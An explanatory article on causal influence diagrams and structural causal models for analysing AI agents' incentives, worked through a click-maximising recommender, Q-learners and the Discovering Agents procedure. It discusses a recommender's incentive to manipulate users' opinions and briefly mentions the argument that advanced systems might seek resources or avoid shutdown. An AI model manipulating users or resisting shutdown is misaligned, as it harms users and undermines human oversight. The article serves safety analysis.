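# Causal influence diagrams, agent incentives and overdetermined outcomes

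## Structural causal models and causal influence diagrams

A causal influence diagram is a graph of a decision problem. Its nodes represent the agent's decision, the quantity the agent tries to maximise, and any other relevant variables. Its arrows show what causes what and what the agent knows when it decides. Decision analysts drew the first influence diagrams in the 1970s to help people make good decisions. AI safety researchers use them to work out what a system trained to maximise an objective has an incentive to observe, respond to or change. *MONA* (2025) uses them to compare a proposed training scheme with ordinary reinforcement learning, and *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) uses them to state the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows.

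A common example is a content recommender. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) describes an algorithm that picks posts for a user in order to get clicks. Its designers want it to show posts that suit the user's interests, not polarising posts that manipulate the user into clicking more predictably. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who says that such a system "changes you in a way that makes you more predictable". The algorithm may have an incentive to change the user's opinions, or any change may be a by-product of showing posts that people like. To tell which, an analyst has to separate the clicks that come from the posts themselves from the clicks that come from the posts' effect on the user.

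### An equation for every variable

A structural causal model (SCM) consists of a set of variables, an equation for each variable that determines its value from its direct causes and a random input, and a probability distribution over the random inputs. The random inputs, called exogenous variables, are independent of one another. Their values determine those of all the other variables, which are called endogenous. No variable may cause itself, even indirectly.

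With invented numbers, an SCM of the recommender needs only three variables. The posts, D, are political (1) or apolitical (0). The opinion the user holds after reading them, O, is strong (1) or mild (0). U is the number of clicks. Suppose for now that the recommender always shows political posts, so that the equation for D is simply D = 1. The random input to O is the type of user. A quarter of users are committed and hold a strong opinion whatever they read; another quarter are steady and hold a mild one whatever they read. The remaining half are impressionable: their opinion is strong after political posts and mild after apolitical ones. The random input to U, written T, is 1 if the user has spare time and 0 if not, with even odds. The equation for clicks is

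$U = 2 + D + 3O + T$

so political posts bring one extra click in themselves and a strong opinion brings three.

A setting is one assignment of values to all the random inputs, such as an impressionable user with no spare time. Three types of user and two values of T make six settings, each of which fixes every variable. For the impressionable user with no spare time, D is 1, so O is 1, and U is 2 + 1 + 3 + 0 = 6.

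An intervention replaces a variable's equation, usually with a constant, and leaves the other equations alone. In the notation of Judea Pearl, the computer scientist who did most to develop SCMs, do(D = 0) swaps the equation D = 1 for D = 0. The value that another variable takes under an intervention is its potential response. In the setting just described, the potential response of opinion to apolitical posts, $O_{D=0}$, is 0, and that of clicks, $U_{D=0}$, is 2. Interventions have effects only downstream. Under do(O = 0) the clicks fall to 3 but the posts stay political, because O does not appear in the equation for D. (An analyst can also put a different equation in place of the old one instead of a constant, which is a soft intervention.)

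The difference between 6 clicks and 2 combines the posts' direct effect with their effect through opinion. A nested counterfactual separates the two. It is the value utility would take if one variable had the value that a different decision would have given it, while everything else followed the actual policy. For the recommender, the analyst first works out which opinion apolitical posts would have produced, then imposes that opinion on the user, keeps the political posts, and counts the clicks. This quantity is written $U_{O_{D=0}}$, and the analyst uses the same setting to compute both the opinion and the clicks.

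| Impressionable user, no spare time | Posts D | Opinion O | Clicks U |
|---|---|---|---|
| What actually happens | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Posts set to apolitical | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Political posts, with the opinion that apolitical posts would have produced | 1 | 0 | 3 |

Of the four clicks that political posts gain from this user, three come through the changed opinion and one comes directly.

The nested counterfactual happens to equal the result of do(O = 0) for this user, but not for a committed user. A committed user with no spare time also clicks 6 times, and do(O = 0) would again reduce that to 3. But apolitical posts would have left the opinion strong, so the nested counterfactual stays at 6. Although a mild opinion would reduce clicks, the recommender's choice of posts does not affect whether this user's opinion is mild or strong.

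Averaged over the six settings, weighted by probability, political posts earn 5.75 clicks per user and apolitical posts earn 3.25. If users saw political posts but had the opinions that apolitical posts would have produced, the average would be 4.25. So 1.5 of the 2.5 extra clicks come from the posts' effect on users' opinions. Everitt and colleagues base their formal definition of an incentive to control a variable on this kind of comparison.

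Structural causal models use full equations rather than just tables of probabilities because some causal questions can't be answered without them. Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, follows Pearl in ranking causal questions on three rungs. Probabilities alone answer questions of association, such as how common strong opinions are among people who saw political posts. Probabilities plus the direction of the arrows answer questions about interventions. Questions about what would have happened to a particular user need the equations. For example, half of all users might hold strong opinions whatever they read, while the other half never do. Alternatively, half might hold strong opinions only after political posts, and the other half only after apolitical ones. In both cases, an experiment that assigned posts at random would find strong opinions in half the users shown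 each kind of post, even though the posts change nobody's opinion in the first case and everybody's in the second.

A nested counterfactual combines the opinion from one hypothetical world with the posts from another. Carey reports that the statisticians Richardson and Robins object to such quantities because they rest on assumptions that no experiment could test, even in principle.

### Decisions, utilities and policies

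An SCM doesn't mark the recommender as an agent, since D has an equation like any other variable. A causal influence diagram (CID) adds this marking. It is a directed acyclic graph, meaning that following the arrows never leads back to the starting point, and its nodes are decisions, utilities or ordinary variables. Diagrams usually show decisions as rectangles and utilities as diamonds. Utility nodes have no outgoing arrows. The recommender's CID so far has three arrows, from posts to opinion, from posts to clicks and from opinion to clicks. An ordinary influence diagram guarantees a causal reading only for the effects of decisions, but in a CID the arrows between the other variables are causal too.

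The graph shows that posts may affect clicks through opinion, but not how large the effect is or whether it is zero in some populations. A structural causal influence model (SCIM, pronounced "skim") adds this information. It consists of a CID, the random inputs, their probabilities, and an equation for every variable except the decisions. The model above becomes a SCIM if we remove the line D = 1 and label D a decision and U a utility.

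Arrows into a decision need separate treatment, because they show what the agent knows. An arrow of this sort is an information link: the agent observes the variable at its tail before it decides. Suppose half of all users dislike politics in their feed, independently of their type, and the recommender can read this off their account settings. Call the new variable H, with 1 for dislike, and let political posts cost three clicks with such a user:

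$U = 2 + D + 3O + T - 3DH$

The diagram now also has an arrow from H to clicks and an information link from H to the posts. The recommender still cannot distinguish an impressionable user from a steady one.

A policy is a rule that gives a decision for every combination of observed values. It may also use the decision's own random input, which lets the agent randomise. An optimal policy maximises expected utility, which is the average over settings of the utility, or of the sum of the utilities if there are several. For users who do not dislike politics, political posts get 5.75 clicks and apolitical posts 3.25, as before. For the others, political posts get 2.75 and apolitical posts 3.25. So the optimal policy shows political posts only to users who do not dislike them, D = 1 − H, and gets 4.5 clicks per user. Without the information link, the best policy would be to show everybody political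 posts, which would get 4.25.

This model has only one optimal policy. For models with several, Everitt and colleagues count an incentive as present only if it appears under all of them.

The policy supplies the equation that the SCIM lacked. Adding D = 1 − H to the model makes it an SCM, in which interventions, potential responses and nested counterfactuals are defined as before. The policy then stays fixed under interventions. If an analyst sets the user's opinion to mild, the recommender does not re-optimize its choice of posts. Setting H to 1 does change the posts, but only because H is an input to the fixed policy.

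### Reading independence off the graph

D-separation can show, without any equations, whether a piece of information could be useful to an agent that already has certain other information. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a system that recommends a daily calorie intake to make its user fit. The right intake depends on the user's physical activity, which the system cannot measure. The system does have a step count from a fitness tracker and an estimate of walking distance, which the tracker computes from the step count alone. The estimate gives some information about the user's activity, but it adds nothing for someone who already has the step count. In technical terms, the step count d-separates the estimate from both activity and fitness.

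Applying the rule in general means tracing every path between the two variables, whichever way the arrows point, and checking each variable along it. A known variable blocks the path if it is in the middle of a chain (A → B → C) or is a common cause (A ← B → C). A common effect (A → B ← C) blocks the path as long as it and everything downstream of it are unknown, and opens the path once any of these becomes known. For example, a burglar and a small earthquake can each set off an alarm. The two are unrelated, but once we know the alarm has rung, learning of an earthquake makes a burglar less likely.

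If the known variables block every path between two variables, the two are d-separated, and they are independent given the known variables in every SCM with that graph. If some path stays open, they are dependent in at least one such SCM, and in almost all of them by a result of Meek that Carey cites. An open path therefore shows that dependence is possible but gives little information about its strength in any given model.

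### Outcomes with more than one sufficient cause

Everyday talk about causes relies on counterfactuals too. An outcome shows but-for dependence on a cause if it would not have occurred without that cause. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001), Gretta cracks an egg, fries it and eats it. Had she not cracked it, she would not have eaten it. We can test for this dependence in an SCM by keeping the setting fixed, intervening to remove the cause, and recomputing the outcome.

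But-for dependence can miss a cause when the outcome could have come about in more than one way. In overdetermination, two or more causes operate, and each would have been enough to produce the outcome. For example, several assassins shoot a victim at the same moment, and any one of the bullets would have been fatal. If any one assassin had not fired, the victim would still have died. In preemption, one cause brings about the outcome, while a backup that would otherwise have done so is cut off. For example, two assassins take aim at a dictator. The first fires and kills him, and the second sees the first pull the trigger and doesn't fire. The first assassin clearly caused the death, but without that shot the second would have fired and the dictator would still have died. The philosopher David Lewis, whose 1973 theory popularized counterfactual accounts of causation, concluded that but-for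 dependence is sufficient but not necessary for causation. Later theories define causes within SCMs to handle such cases.

In such cases, a test that changes one cause at a time can miss that cause's effect, because the other cause can still produce the outcome alone. The nested counterfactual above also changes one variable at a time, so it can miss an effect when the decision secures utility through two variables and either would have been enough.

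### Origins of the framework

Influence diagrams came out of decision analysis. According to *Comment on Influence Diagram Retrospective*, analysts first used them in 1973 to model political conflicts in the Persian Gulf and to put a value on the information that the US Defense Intelligence Agency was collecting. The region had too many possible scenarios for a conventional decision tree. *Influence Diagrams* (Howard and Matheson, 2005; first published in 1984) presented the diagram as a description that a computer could process and that people without technical training could read.

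Structural models have a separate history. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* traces causal modelling to the biologist and statistician Sewall Wright in the 1920s and counts Pearl's work among the most influential since. Daphne Koller and Brian Milch extended influence diagrams to problems with several agents, which *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) describes as the first synthesis of Pearl's approach with game theory. The model with equations for everything except the decisions dates from 2002, when the statistician Philip Dawid proposed it as the "functional influence diagram". The Howard canonical form is similar but permits counterfactuals only about variables downstream of the decision. Everitt and colleagues point out that this is not enough to ask how an agent would respond to an upstream change.

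The safety work dates from 2019, when Everitt and colleagues defined an incentive to intervene on a variable. An agent has this incentive if it could obtain more utility by setting the variable at will. A year later, Carey and colleagues objected that this definition overstates what shapes an agent's behaviour. Under it, a chess program always has an incentive to intervene on whether its opponent resigns immediately, even when none of its moves could cause the resignation. Carey and colleagues introduced the SCIM to define incentives that account for what the decision can affect.

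## Which variables an agent can influence

An account of incentives that excludes variables the agent cannot influence, such as a chess opponent's immediate resignation, needs a way to identify them. The diagram identifies some of them. If no directed path leads from the decision D to a variable X, then D cannot affect X in any setting. If there is a path, D may or may not affect X, depending on the equations and probabilities.

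### Variables with no path from the decision

The no-path result follows from how a structural causal model computes its values. For any one setting of the random inputs, the variables that D has no path to can be computed in causal order, each after its direct causes. The first has no direct causes, so its value depends only on its random input and is the same whatever D is. Each later variable depends on its own random input and its direct causes. None of those causes can be D or downstream of D, because then D would have a path to the variable. The direct causes therefore come earlier in the order and have already been shown to keep their values when D changes, so the variable keeps its value too. This applies to every variable in the order, including X.

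Everitt and colleagues take this result from a 1997 paper by Galles and Pearl. The result still holds if the analyst fixes other variables by intervention at the same time.

In the recommender model, an arrow runs from the user's dislike of politics to the posts, but no arrow runs from the posts to the dislike. The optimal policy shows political posts only to users who do not dislike them, so anyone who saw the posts could infer the user's attitude with certainty. The decision carries information about that attitude but does not influence it, because forcing the recommender to show political posts would not change how the user feels about politics.

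The guarantee depends on the diagram being correct. If the analyst has left out an arrow, the agent may be able to influence a variable that the diagram shows it cannot. Everitt and colleagues accept that the analyst must know the causal relationships, but point out that for an AI system these often follow from its design and objective.

### Possible and actual influence

For D actually to influence X, there must be two decisions, d and d′, and a setting ε with positive probability in which X differs:

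$X_{d}(\varepsilon) \neq X_{d'}(\varepsilon)$

In the recommender model, the posts influence the opinions of impressionable users, who make up half the population. If all users were either committed or steady, the diagram could still include the arrow from posts to opinion, but the posts would not influence anyone's opinion.

A path can also fail to transmit influence even when every arrow on it represents a real effect. Suppose a decision can turn a traffic light from green to amber, and drivers stop only at red. The decision affects the light and the light affects the drivers, but the decision does not affect the drivers. Two paths can cancel each other out. If A and B both copy the decision D, and X = A − B, then X is 0 whatever the agent decides.

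The definition compares values within a setting rather than averages across settings, so posts that push half of all users one way and half the other influence every user, even if the average stays the same.

In decision analysis, David Heckerman and Ross Shachter had already used "responsiveness" for whether a decision affects a variable, as Everitt and colleagues explain. The similar-sounding term "response incentive" concerns influence in the opposite direction, from a variable to the decision.

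### An outside event that is enough by itself

Suppose D is whether a garden sprinkler runs, E is whether it rains, and X is whether the lawn gets wet. It rains with probability p, independently of the sprinkler, and either source of water is enough:

$X = D \text{ or } E$

| Weather | Probability | Lawn with sprinkler off | Lawn with sprinkler on | Does the decision change X? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
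| No rain (E = 0) | 1 − p | Dry (0) | Wet (1) | Yes |
| Rain (E = 1) | p | Wet (1) | Wet (1) | No |

The decision D changes X only when E is 0, which happens with probability 1 − p. If it rains on three days in ten, the sprinkler makes a difference on the other seven. If p is 1, D has no influence on X, but the arrow from D to X remains and D still appears in the equation.

On a rainy day, the decision to turn on the sprinkler does not influence whether the lawn is wet, because influence is defined here as but-for dependence on the decision, and the rain would have wet the lawn anyway. This is true even though the sprinkler delivers as much water as on a dry day, enough to wet the lawn by itself. The same holds if E is another agent's action, such as a neighbour using a hose, rather than rain.

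The arrow in the diagram is the same in both kinds of weather. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge this kind of limitation when they write that causal diagrams "struggle to express dynamically changing causal relationships". An analyst who has the equation can still work out the influence separately for each value of E. The difference matters if the agent sees the weather before it decides. An agent that has seen rain knows it cannot affect whether the lawn gets wet, while an agent that hasn't seen the weather has a chance of 1 − p of making a difference.

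A game tree has a separate branch for each course of events, and different branches can contain different variables. Carey explains that this makes interventions harder to define, because a variable's probability under an intervention may be undefined if the variable does not exist in some branches.

### Diagrams that fit the same data

A diagram that is causal downstream of D and statistical elsewhere is enough to determine what D affects, but most questions about incentives require more. Everitt and colleagues show this with two pairs of diagrams, and Carey supplies equations for them.

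In the first pair of models, D is 0 or 1 and W copies D. One model has an arrow from W to utility, with U = W + D, and the other has no such arrow, with U = 2D. Both give the same joint distribution of D, W and U under any policy, so data on the agent's behaviour cannot distinguish them. They differ only when an experimenter changes W without changing D.

| | U = W + D | U = 2D |
|---|---|---|
| D = 0, so W = 0 | 0 | 0 |
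| D = 1, so W = 1 | 2 | 2 |
| D = 1, with W set to 0 | 1 | 2 |

If W affects utility, the diagram without the arrow omits half of what the agent gains from choosing D = 1. It is still a valid influence diagram by Heckerman and Shachter's weaker standard, because every variable that responds to the decision is downstream of it. Everitt and colleagues add that W has value of control, meaning the agent would gain from being able to set W directly. With Carey's equations, the agent would gain from this only if W can exceed 1, because D = 1 already makes W equal 1.

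The second pair reverses an arrow between two variables that the decision does not affect. In one model, Y is random, W copies Y, and U = W + D. In the other, W is random and Y copies W. Y and W always match, so the joint distributions are again the same. But setting Y to 1 guarantees that W is 1 in the first model and leaves W unchanged in the second, so controlling Y would benefit the agent only in the first. Everitt and colleagues also use this pair to show that a reversed arrow can hide a response incentive. Carey's equations do not produce a response incentive, because D = 1 is the best decision whatever Y is.

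The two diagrams in each pair match in what D influences, which is W in the first pair and neither W nor Y in the second. They differ in how the remaining variables affect one another, and therefore in whether a change in one of them has any value to the agent.

### Two models of one learner

Even a fully causal diagram depends on what the analyst treats as the decision and its objective. Carey illustrates this with a system trained by Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning. The system estimates the reward to expect from each action in each state and picks the action with the highest estimate. Carey credits the example to the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano.

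One model treats the whole learner as the agent. It chooses an action, the action affects the next state of the environment, and the next state affects the reward, which is the utility. In the other model, the agent is only the component that picks the action with the highest estimate. Its utility is that estimate, which depends on the current state and the action but not on the next state, so any effect on the next state counts as a side effect.

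Suppose one action leads to a next state with a reward of 10, and the other to a next state with a reward of 2. The learner has estimated both rewards correctly and picks the better action. If we keep that action but substitute the next state that the other action would have produced, utility falls from 10 to 2 in the first model but stays at 10 in the second, because the estimate does not depend on the next state.

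Both models describe the same machine, and in both the action influences the next state. The learner prefers this action because of the state it leads to, which is where the estimate of 10 came from. So an analyst who used only the second model could conclude that the learner has no incentive to control its environment, even though its effects on the environment may be, in Carey's words, "finely-tuned to the agent's objective".

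### Finding the decisions by experiment

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar et al., 2022) proposes using experiments to determine which variables are decisions. It defines agents, roughly, as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions affected the world differently. For example, a firm would change its price if its customers became more sensitive to price, but a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

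To represent this adaptation, they give each variable a mechanism node, which stands for the rule that links the variable to its direct causes. The mechanism node of a decision is the policy. Arrows can run between mechanism nodes, so a policy can depend on how other parts of the world work. Intervening on an ordinary variable, as in the examples so far, changes its value after the agent has settled on a policy, so the policy stays fixed. Intervening on a mechanism changes the rule itself, and the agent can learn of the change and adapt its policy.

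The main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares on an icy floor. The mouse chooses left or right and ends up on that side with probability 0.75; otherwise it slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left otherwise. Going right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and going left with probability 0.3. If an experimenter moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, going left becomes the better choice, and a mouse that knows about the change goes left. The same happens if the ice becomes so slippery that the mouse usually ends up on the side it did not choose.

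The experimenter looks for arrows by holding everything fixed except two nodes, varying one of them and checking whether the other responds. For the mouse, the experimenter finds arrows into the policy from the mechanism that links the mouse's choice to its position and from the mechanism that links its position to getting the cheese.

Further tests distinguish what the mouse values for its own sake from what is only useful to it. When the experimenter cuts the link between position and cheese, the mouse stops adapting to the ice, so it valued position only as a means to the cheese. Getting the cheese has no further effects to cut, and the mouse keeps adapting to the cheese's location until its choice no longer affects anything. The procedure therefore labels the choice a decision and the cheese a utility.

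Whether something passes the test can depend on whether the process that created it is considered part of the system. A thermostat would not adapt if its heater began to cool the room, but its designers would have built it differently if they had known the heater would do this. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the thermostat as an agent only when its design process is included. Similarly, they count the training process of a reinforcement learner as an agent, but generally not the finished policy, because it no longer changes.

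The proof that the procedure recovers the correct diagram rests on five assumptions:

- Directed paths from each agent's decisions to its own utilities connect all of these into one group, and no two agents share a utility.
- Agents choose the best policy available in every situation, including after every intervention on a mechanism.
- Agents break ties between equally good policies in a fixed order, so they never switch without a reason.
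- Only decisions have mechanisms that adapt for the sake of downstream effects.
- The experimenter can make any variable depend on its direct causes in any way.

Kenton and colleagues consider the first assumption the most restrictive. It fails when a human and a robot share one utility, and the procedure then assigns all their decisions to a single agent. It also fails when an agent's decision affects only someone else's utility, and the procedure then misses that agent. The last assumption is also hard to meet in practice, since few experimenters can change every causal relationship in a real system and let the agent learn the result.

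The method has nonetheless exposed an ambiguity in earlier work. Everitt and colleagues proposed rewarding a recommender for predicted clicks, computed from a model of the user's original opinions, so that no path to utility would run through the user's opinions after reading the posts. Kenton and colleagues reply that designers commonly train such predictions on past user data, which reflect how posts change opinions. If users began to react differently, the predictions would change and so would the recommender's policy, which means the policy is adapting to its own effect on users. The original diagram looks the same whether or not the designers train the predictions this way. Kenton and colleagues conclude that analysts can rely on the diagram alone only if no mechanism except a policy depends on another mechanism.

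They also apply the procedure to a system resembling the Q-learner, in which an "actor" picks actions and a "critic" estimates their rewards. They find two agents with different utilities, and say a new incentive concept is needed to capture the pair's joint influence. If an analyst merges the two into one agent, the next state again lies on the path to utility.

The result still depends on which variables the analyst includes. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that if the model omits a utility, the procedure labels that utility's direct causes as utilities instead. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) objects that the procedure finds an agent in a model with mechanism nodes but none in essentially the same model without them. It also argues for a measure of degree over a yes-or-no verdict. Roman Leventov, commenting on an online summary of *Discovering Agents*, argues that there is no clear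 line between mechanisms and ordinary variables. People can change their policy after a single event, so a policy need not stay fixed throughout an interaction. These objections weaken the claim that the procedure can discover agents from data alone. Once an analyst has chosen the variables, the experiments can still show that a supposed decision does not adapt, or that something drawn as a fixed part of the environment does.

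### Limits on decisions and links between models

*The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* extends the SCIM by letting the available decisions depend on the circumstances. For example, a consumer cannot spend more than their savings and income. Influence requires at least two available decisions to compare, so a consumer with neither savings nor income cannot influence anything by choosing how much to spend.

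The extended model can also leave some variables without an equation or a probability distribution. If rain were such a variable in the sprinkler example, the model would still show that the sprinkler matters on dry days and not on wet ones. But 1 − p would have no value until someone supplied the probability of rain.

Models can also be joined at their open variables. The paper calls the shared variables a bridge, and an earlier decision can affect the later model only through them. In the paper's example, a consumer divides their money between two periods. Ignoring interest, someone who has 100 and spends 60 in the first period takes 40 into the second. The bridge consists only of these savings, since nothing else connects the two periods.

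The paper then adds habits. Someone used to spending 60 enjoys a given amount of later spending less than someone used to spending 30. First-period spending now affects second-period utility through savings and habit, so the bridge has to include both. If an analyst kept only savings in the bridge and held them at 40, first-period spending would seem to have no further influence on the second period, although it would still affect second-period utility through habit.

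A structural causal decision process repeats a model of this kind each period, with the final values of one period becoming the starting values of the next. An analyst can then trace how a decision affects later periods through these values. The arrows within each period are the same in every period, so the equations still have to represent any link that works only in some circumstances.

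## When an agent has an incentive to control a variable

An agent's decision can influence variables that don't affect its utility. For example, the posts a recommender system chooses may start family arguments that earn no clicks. The agent's utility can also depend on variables that its decision cannot influence, such as rainy weather that brings more clicks. Definitions of an incentive to control a variable differ mainly in how they treat these two cases.

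### Value of control

A variable has value of control if the agent would gain from being able to choose the variable's equation. In symbols, X has value of control if some new equation g for X satisfies

$\max_{\pi} E_{\pi}[U] < \max_{\pi} E_{\pi}[U_{g}]$

where $U_g$ is the utility with g in place of X's own equation. The agent picks the best policy on each side, so it can adapt its decisions to the new equation.

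The recommender's best policy gets 4.5 clicks per user. If it could make every user's opinion strong, it could get 6 by showing political posts only to users who do not dislike them. If it could instead remove everyone's dislike of politics, it could get 5.75. Both variables therefore have value of control, even though the posts have no effect on whether users dislike politics.

The agent chooses an equation and not just a constant because some variables are useful for the information they carry. Everitt, Fox and colleagues, in *Incentives from a causal perspective*, describe Mr Jones, who reads a weather forecast before deciding whether to water his lawn. A forecast fixed at "sunny" would be useless to him, but one that followed the weather more closely would help him water on the right days. So the forecast has value of control, and so does the weather. The arrival of the morning newspaper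 has no value of control because it doesn't affect the grass, even though Mr Jones sees whether the paper has come before he decides.

To check whether a graph admits value of control for a variable X, the analyst first deletes the information links that cannot help the agent. An information link is deleted if its observation is d-separated from the utilities downstream of the decision, given the decision and the other observations. The graph admits value of control for X if and only if a directed path still leads from X to a utility. The newspaper fails this test because its only path to the grass went through a deleted link. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) uses the term "intervention incentive" and distinguishes direct incentives from indirect ones. Mr Jones's incentive to control the weather is direct because the weather affects the grass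 by a path that does not go through his decision. His incentive to improve the forecast is indirect because a better forecast helps only by improving his decision.

Value of control doesn't depend on what the agent is able to do, a flaw that Carey and colleagues illustrate with a chess program. If the program wins 60% of its games, control over its opponent's resignation would raise that to 100%, so the resignation has a high value of control. But this gives the program no reason to prefer one move to another, because no move affects whether the opponent resigns. Value of control is still useful for anticipating what an agent might do with abilities it does not yet have.

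### Building the instrumental control incentive

Carey and colleagues build their replacement in two steps. Their example is a lecturer who wants students to do well in a test and must decide whether to put a lecture online. They first check whether a variable X affects utility by comparing U with $U_x$, the utility after setting X to some value x. Attendance affects test results, and so does student illness, because ill students stay away. They then check whether the decision affects X by comparing X with $X_d$, its potential response to another decision d. Putting the lecture online changes attendance but does not make anyone ill.

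Passing both checks separately is not enough, because the decision may change X in a way that makes no difference further along, as with the traffic light that only turns amber. The analyst therefore has to combine the two checks in the nested counterfactual $U_{X_d}$, which sets X to the value it would have had under a different decision.

An instrumental control incentive (ICI) on X is present when, for every optimal policy π\*, there are a decision context $\mathbf{pa}_D$ with positive probability and an alternative decision d such that

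$E_{\pi^*}[U_{X_d} \mid \mathbf{pa}_D] \neq E_{\pi^*}[U \mid \mathbf{pa}_D]$

A decision context is one combination of values that the agent may observe before it decides. The incentive needs to appear in only one context and for only one alternative decision, but it must appear under every optimal policy. The last requirement rules out variables that the agent can do without. Suppose a salesperson can take a fixed wage of 1 or work on commission, which always leads to a sale and so also pays 1. If the sale fell through, a salesperson on commission would lose 1, but one on the fixed wage would lose nothing. Since taking the wage is also optimal, the salesperson has no ICI on the sale.

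In statistics, the natural indirect effect of a treatment is the part of its effect that passes through an intermediate variable. Carey and colleagues point out that an ICI on X amounts to a nonzero average natural indirect effect through X under every optimal policy. Effects on different users can cancel in this average. If stronger opinions led half of the impressionable users to click three more times and the other half to click three fewer times, the average effect through opinion would be zero. There would then be no ICI on opinion, even though the posts would still influence those users' opinions and clicks.

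Everitt, Fox and colleagues explain the definition by splitting the decision into two copies. One copy affects the world only through X, and the other affects it in every other way. An instrumental control incentive (ICI) is present if changing the first copy changes the agent's utility. This isolates the influence the agent already has through X, whereas giving the agent full control of X would instead test for value of control.

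### The recommender's incentive

The recommender has one optimal policy and two decision contexts, one for users who dislike politics and one for users who do not. In each context, the analyst keeps the posts the policy selects but gives users the opinions that the other kind of post would have produced.

| User | Posts shown | Expected clicks | Expected clicks with the opinions that the other posts would have produced |
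|---|---|---|---|
| Does not dislike politics | Political | 5.75 | 4.25 |
| Dislikes politics | Apolitical | 3.25 | 4.75 |

Either row alone establishes an ICI on opinion. There is no ICI on the dislike of politics, even though its value of control is 1.25 clicks, because the other posts would not have changed that dislike.

In the first row, the recommender gains 1.5 clicks per user from the opinions its posts produce, which is the manipulation its designers are worried about. In the second, it would get more clicks if users had stronger opinions, but the posts that strengthen opinions would annoy users, so it gives up those clicks for a larger gain. Carey describes an ICI as a fall in performance when the agent's influence through a variable changes, but the formula requires only a difference, so a rise counts too. An ICI alone therefore does not show that the agent chose its decision in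 order to bring about X's actual value.

Conditioning on the context also matters. If the analyst swapped the two groups' opinions and then averaged over all users, the result would be 4.5 clicks, the same as before the swap.

Carey presents the ICI as a precise version of the idea of an instrumental goal, something an agent pursues because it helps with something else. AI safety researchers have argued that advanced systems with very different final goals might all seek resources or try to avoid being shut down. The ICI captures the instrumental part of this argument for one agent in one model. To find out whether many agents share the incentive, an analyst would have to compare models with different utilities.

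### The graphical criterion and its proof

A CID with one decision admits an ICI on X if and only if a directed path leads from the decision through X to a utility. X can be the utility at the end of the path, so the CID can admit an ICI on the clicks.

The proof has two directions. The first, soundness, is that without such a path no model with this graph has an ICI on X. If the graph has no path from D through X to a utility, one of two things must be true:

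- D has no path to X. Then X has the same value in every setting whatever the agent decides, so $X_d = X$, and imposing $X_d$ changes nothing.
- D has a path to X, but X has no path to a utility. Then imposing any value on X leaves every utility as it was.

In both cases, $U_{X_d}(\varepsilon) = U(\varepsilon)$ in every setting ε and under every policy, so the expected utilities are equal in every context and there is no ICI.

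The second direction, completeness, is that whenever the path exists, at least one model with this graph has an ICI on X. Carey proves this by constructing one. Take a path from D through X to a utility U, and write it as

$D \to Z_1 \to \dots \to X \to \dots \to U$

Let D be 0 or 1, let every later variable on the path copy the one before it, and set every variable off the path to 0. Utility then equals D, so the only optimal policy is D = 1, which gives an expected utility of 1. If the agent had chosen D = 0, X would have been 0. Setting X to 0 while D stays at 1 makes every later variable on the path 0, including utility. X has an ICI because this change to X alone lowers utility from 1 to 0.

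For the recommender, the path runs from posts through opinion to clicks. The construction sets opinion equal to posts and clicks equal to opinion, and it gives the direct arrow from posts to clicks no effect.

### What a graph admits and what a model contains

Completeness guarantees that some equations and probabilities on the graph would produce an ICI, but an analyst's own model may have different ones. If every user were committed or steady, the recommender's graph would still admit an ICI on opinion, but the model would have none because no post would change anyone's opinion. The construction also disables every path except one. In a model where the decision influences utility through several paths, changing one variable at a time may leave utility unchanged. Carey states the definition for sets of variables as well as single ones, which matters when several causes are each sufficient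 for an outcome.

If the diagram is correct, a missing path is therefore strong evidence that the agent has no incentive to control the variable, while a path shows only that an incentive is possible. Carey says researchers have not yet established how often models contain the incentives their graphs allow. For d-separation, an open path implies dependence in almost all models, and he suggests a similar argument might work for incentives. Even that argument would not show how strong an incentive is. The criteria are most useful when experts know which variables affect which but not by how much. Someone with plenty of experimental data may be able to measure the relevant behaviour directly, without the graph.

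Everitt, Fox and colleagues call the ICI a refinement of value of control, limited to variables that the agent can influence. This is right for graphs, since any path from the decision through X to a utility includes a path from X to a utility, but it can fail in a particular model. In the copying construction, X has an ICI, but if X can only be 0 or 1, the agent would gain nothing from controlling it directly, because setting D = 1 already gives X its best value.

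With more than one decision, the incentive at one can depend on the policy at the others. Carey gives the example of an agent that enters two digits, one after the other, and earns 1 if they open a lock whose combination is 9, 9. If the first digit is 9, the second decision has an ICI on the second digit, because only a 9 will open the lock. If the first digit is 8, the lock stays shut whatever comes second, so there is no ICI. An analyst therefore has to specify whether the incentive must hold for all policies at the other decisions, for all optimal ones, or for at least one. The single-decision criterion can still rule out all three versions if the analyst treats the other decisions as ordinary variables. When no path from the remaining decision to a utility passes through X, that decision has no ICI on X under any version.

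### Impact incentives

An ICI ignores side effects. Suppose strong opinions no longer bring extra clicks, and political posts simply attract one more click than apolitical ones, except among users who dislike politics:

$U = 2 + D + T - 3DH$

The optimal policy is the same as before. Half of all users see political posts, and half of those are impressionable, so a quarter of all users end up with strong opinions they would not have formed if shown apolitical posts. Opinion no longer has a path to clicks, so it has no instrumental control incentive (ICI), but the effect on these users is the same.

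Carey introduces the impact incentive to cover both such effects and instrumental ones. The analyst chooses a baseline policy, a measure of distance between values of X, and a threshold. There is an impact incentive on X if every optimal policy, in at least one setting, moves X further than the threshold from its value under the baseline policy. In the example, the baseline policy could be to show everyone apolitical posts, and the distance between a strong opinion and a mild one could be 1. The optimal policy then moves the opinion of an impressionable user who does not dislike politics by 1, so there is an impact incentive for any threshold below 1.

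The result depends on the baseline. If the baseline policy showed everybody political posts, the affected users would be the impressionable ones who dislike politics, because the optimal policy leaves their opinions mild. If the baseline were the optimal policy itself, there would be no impact.

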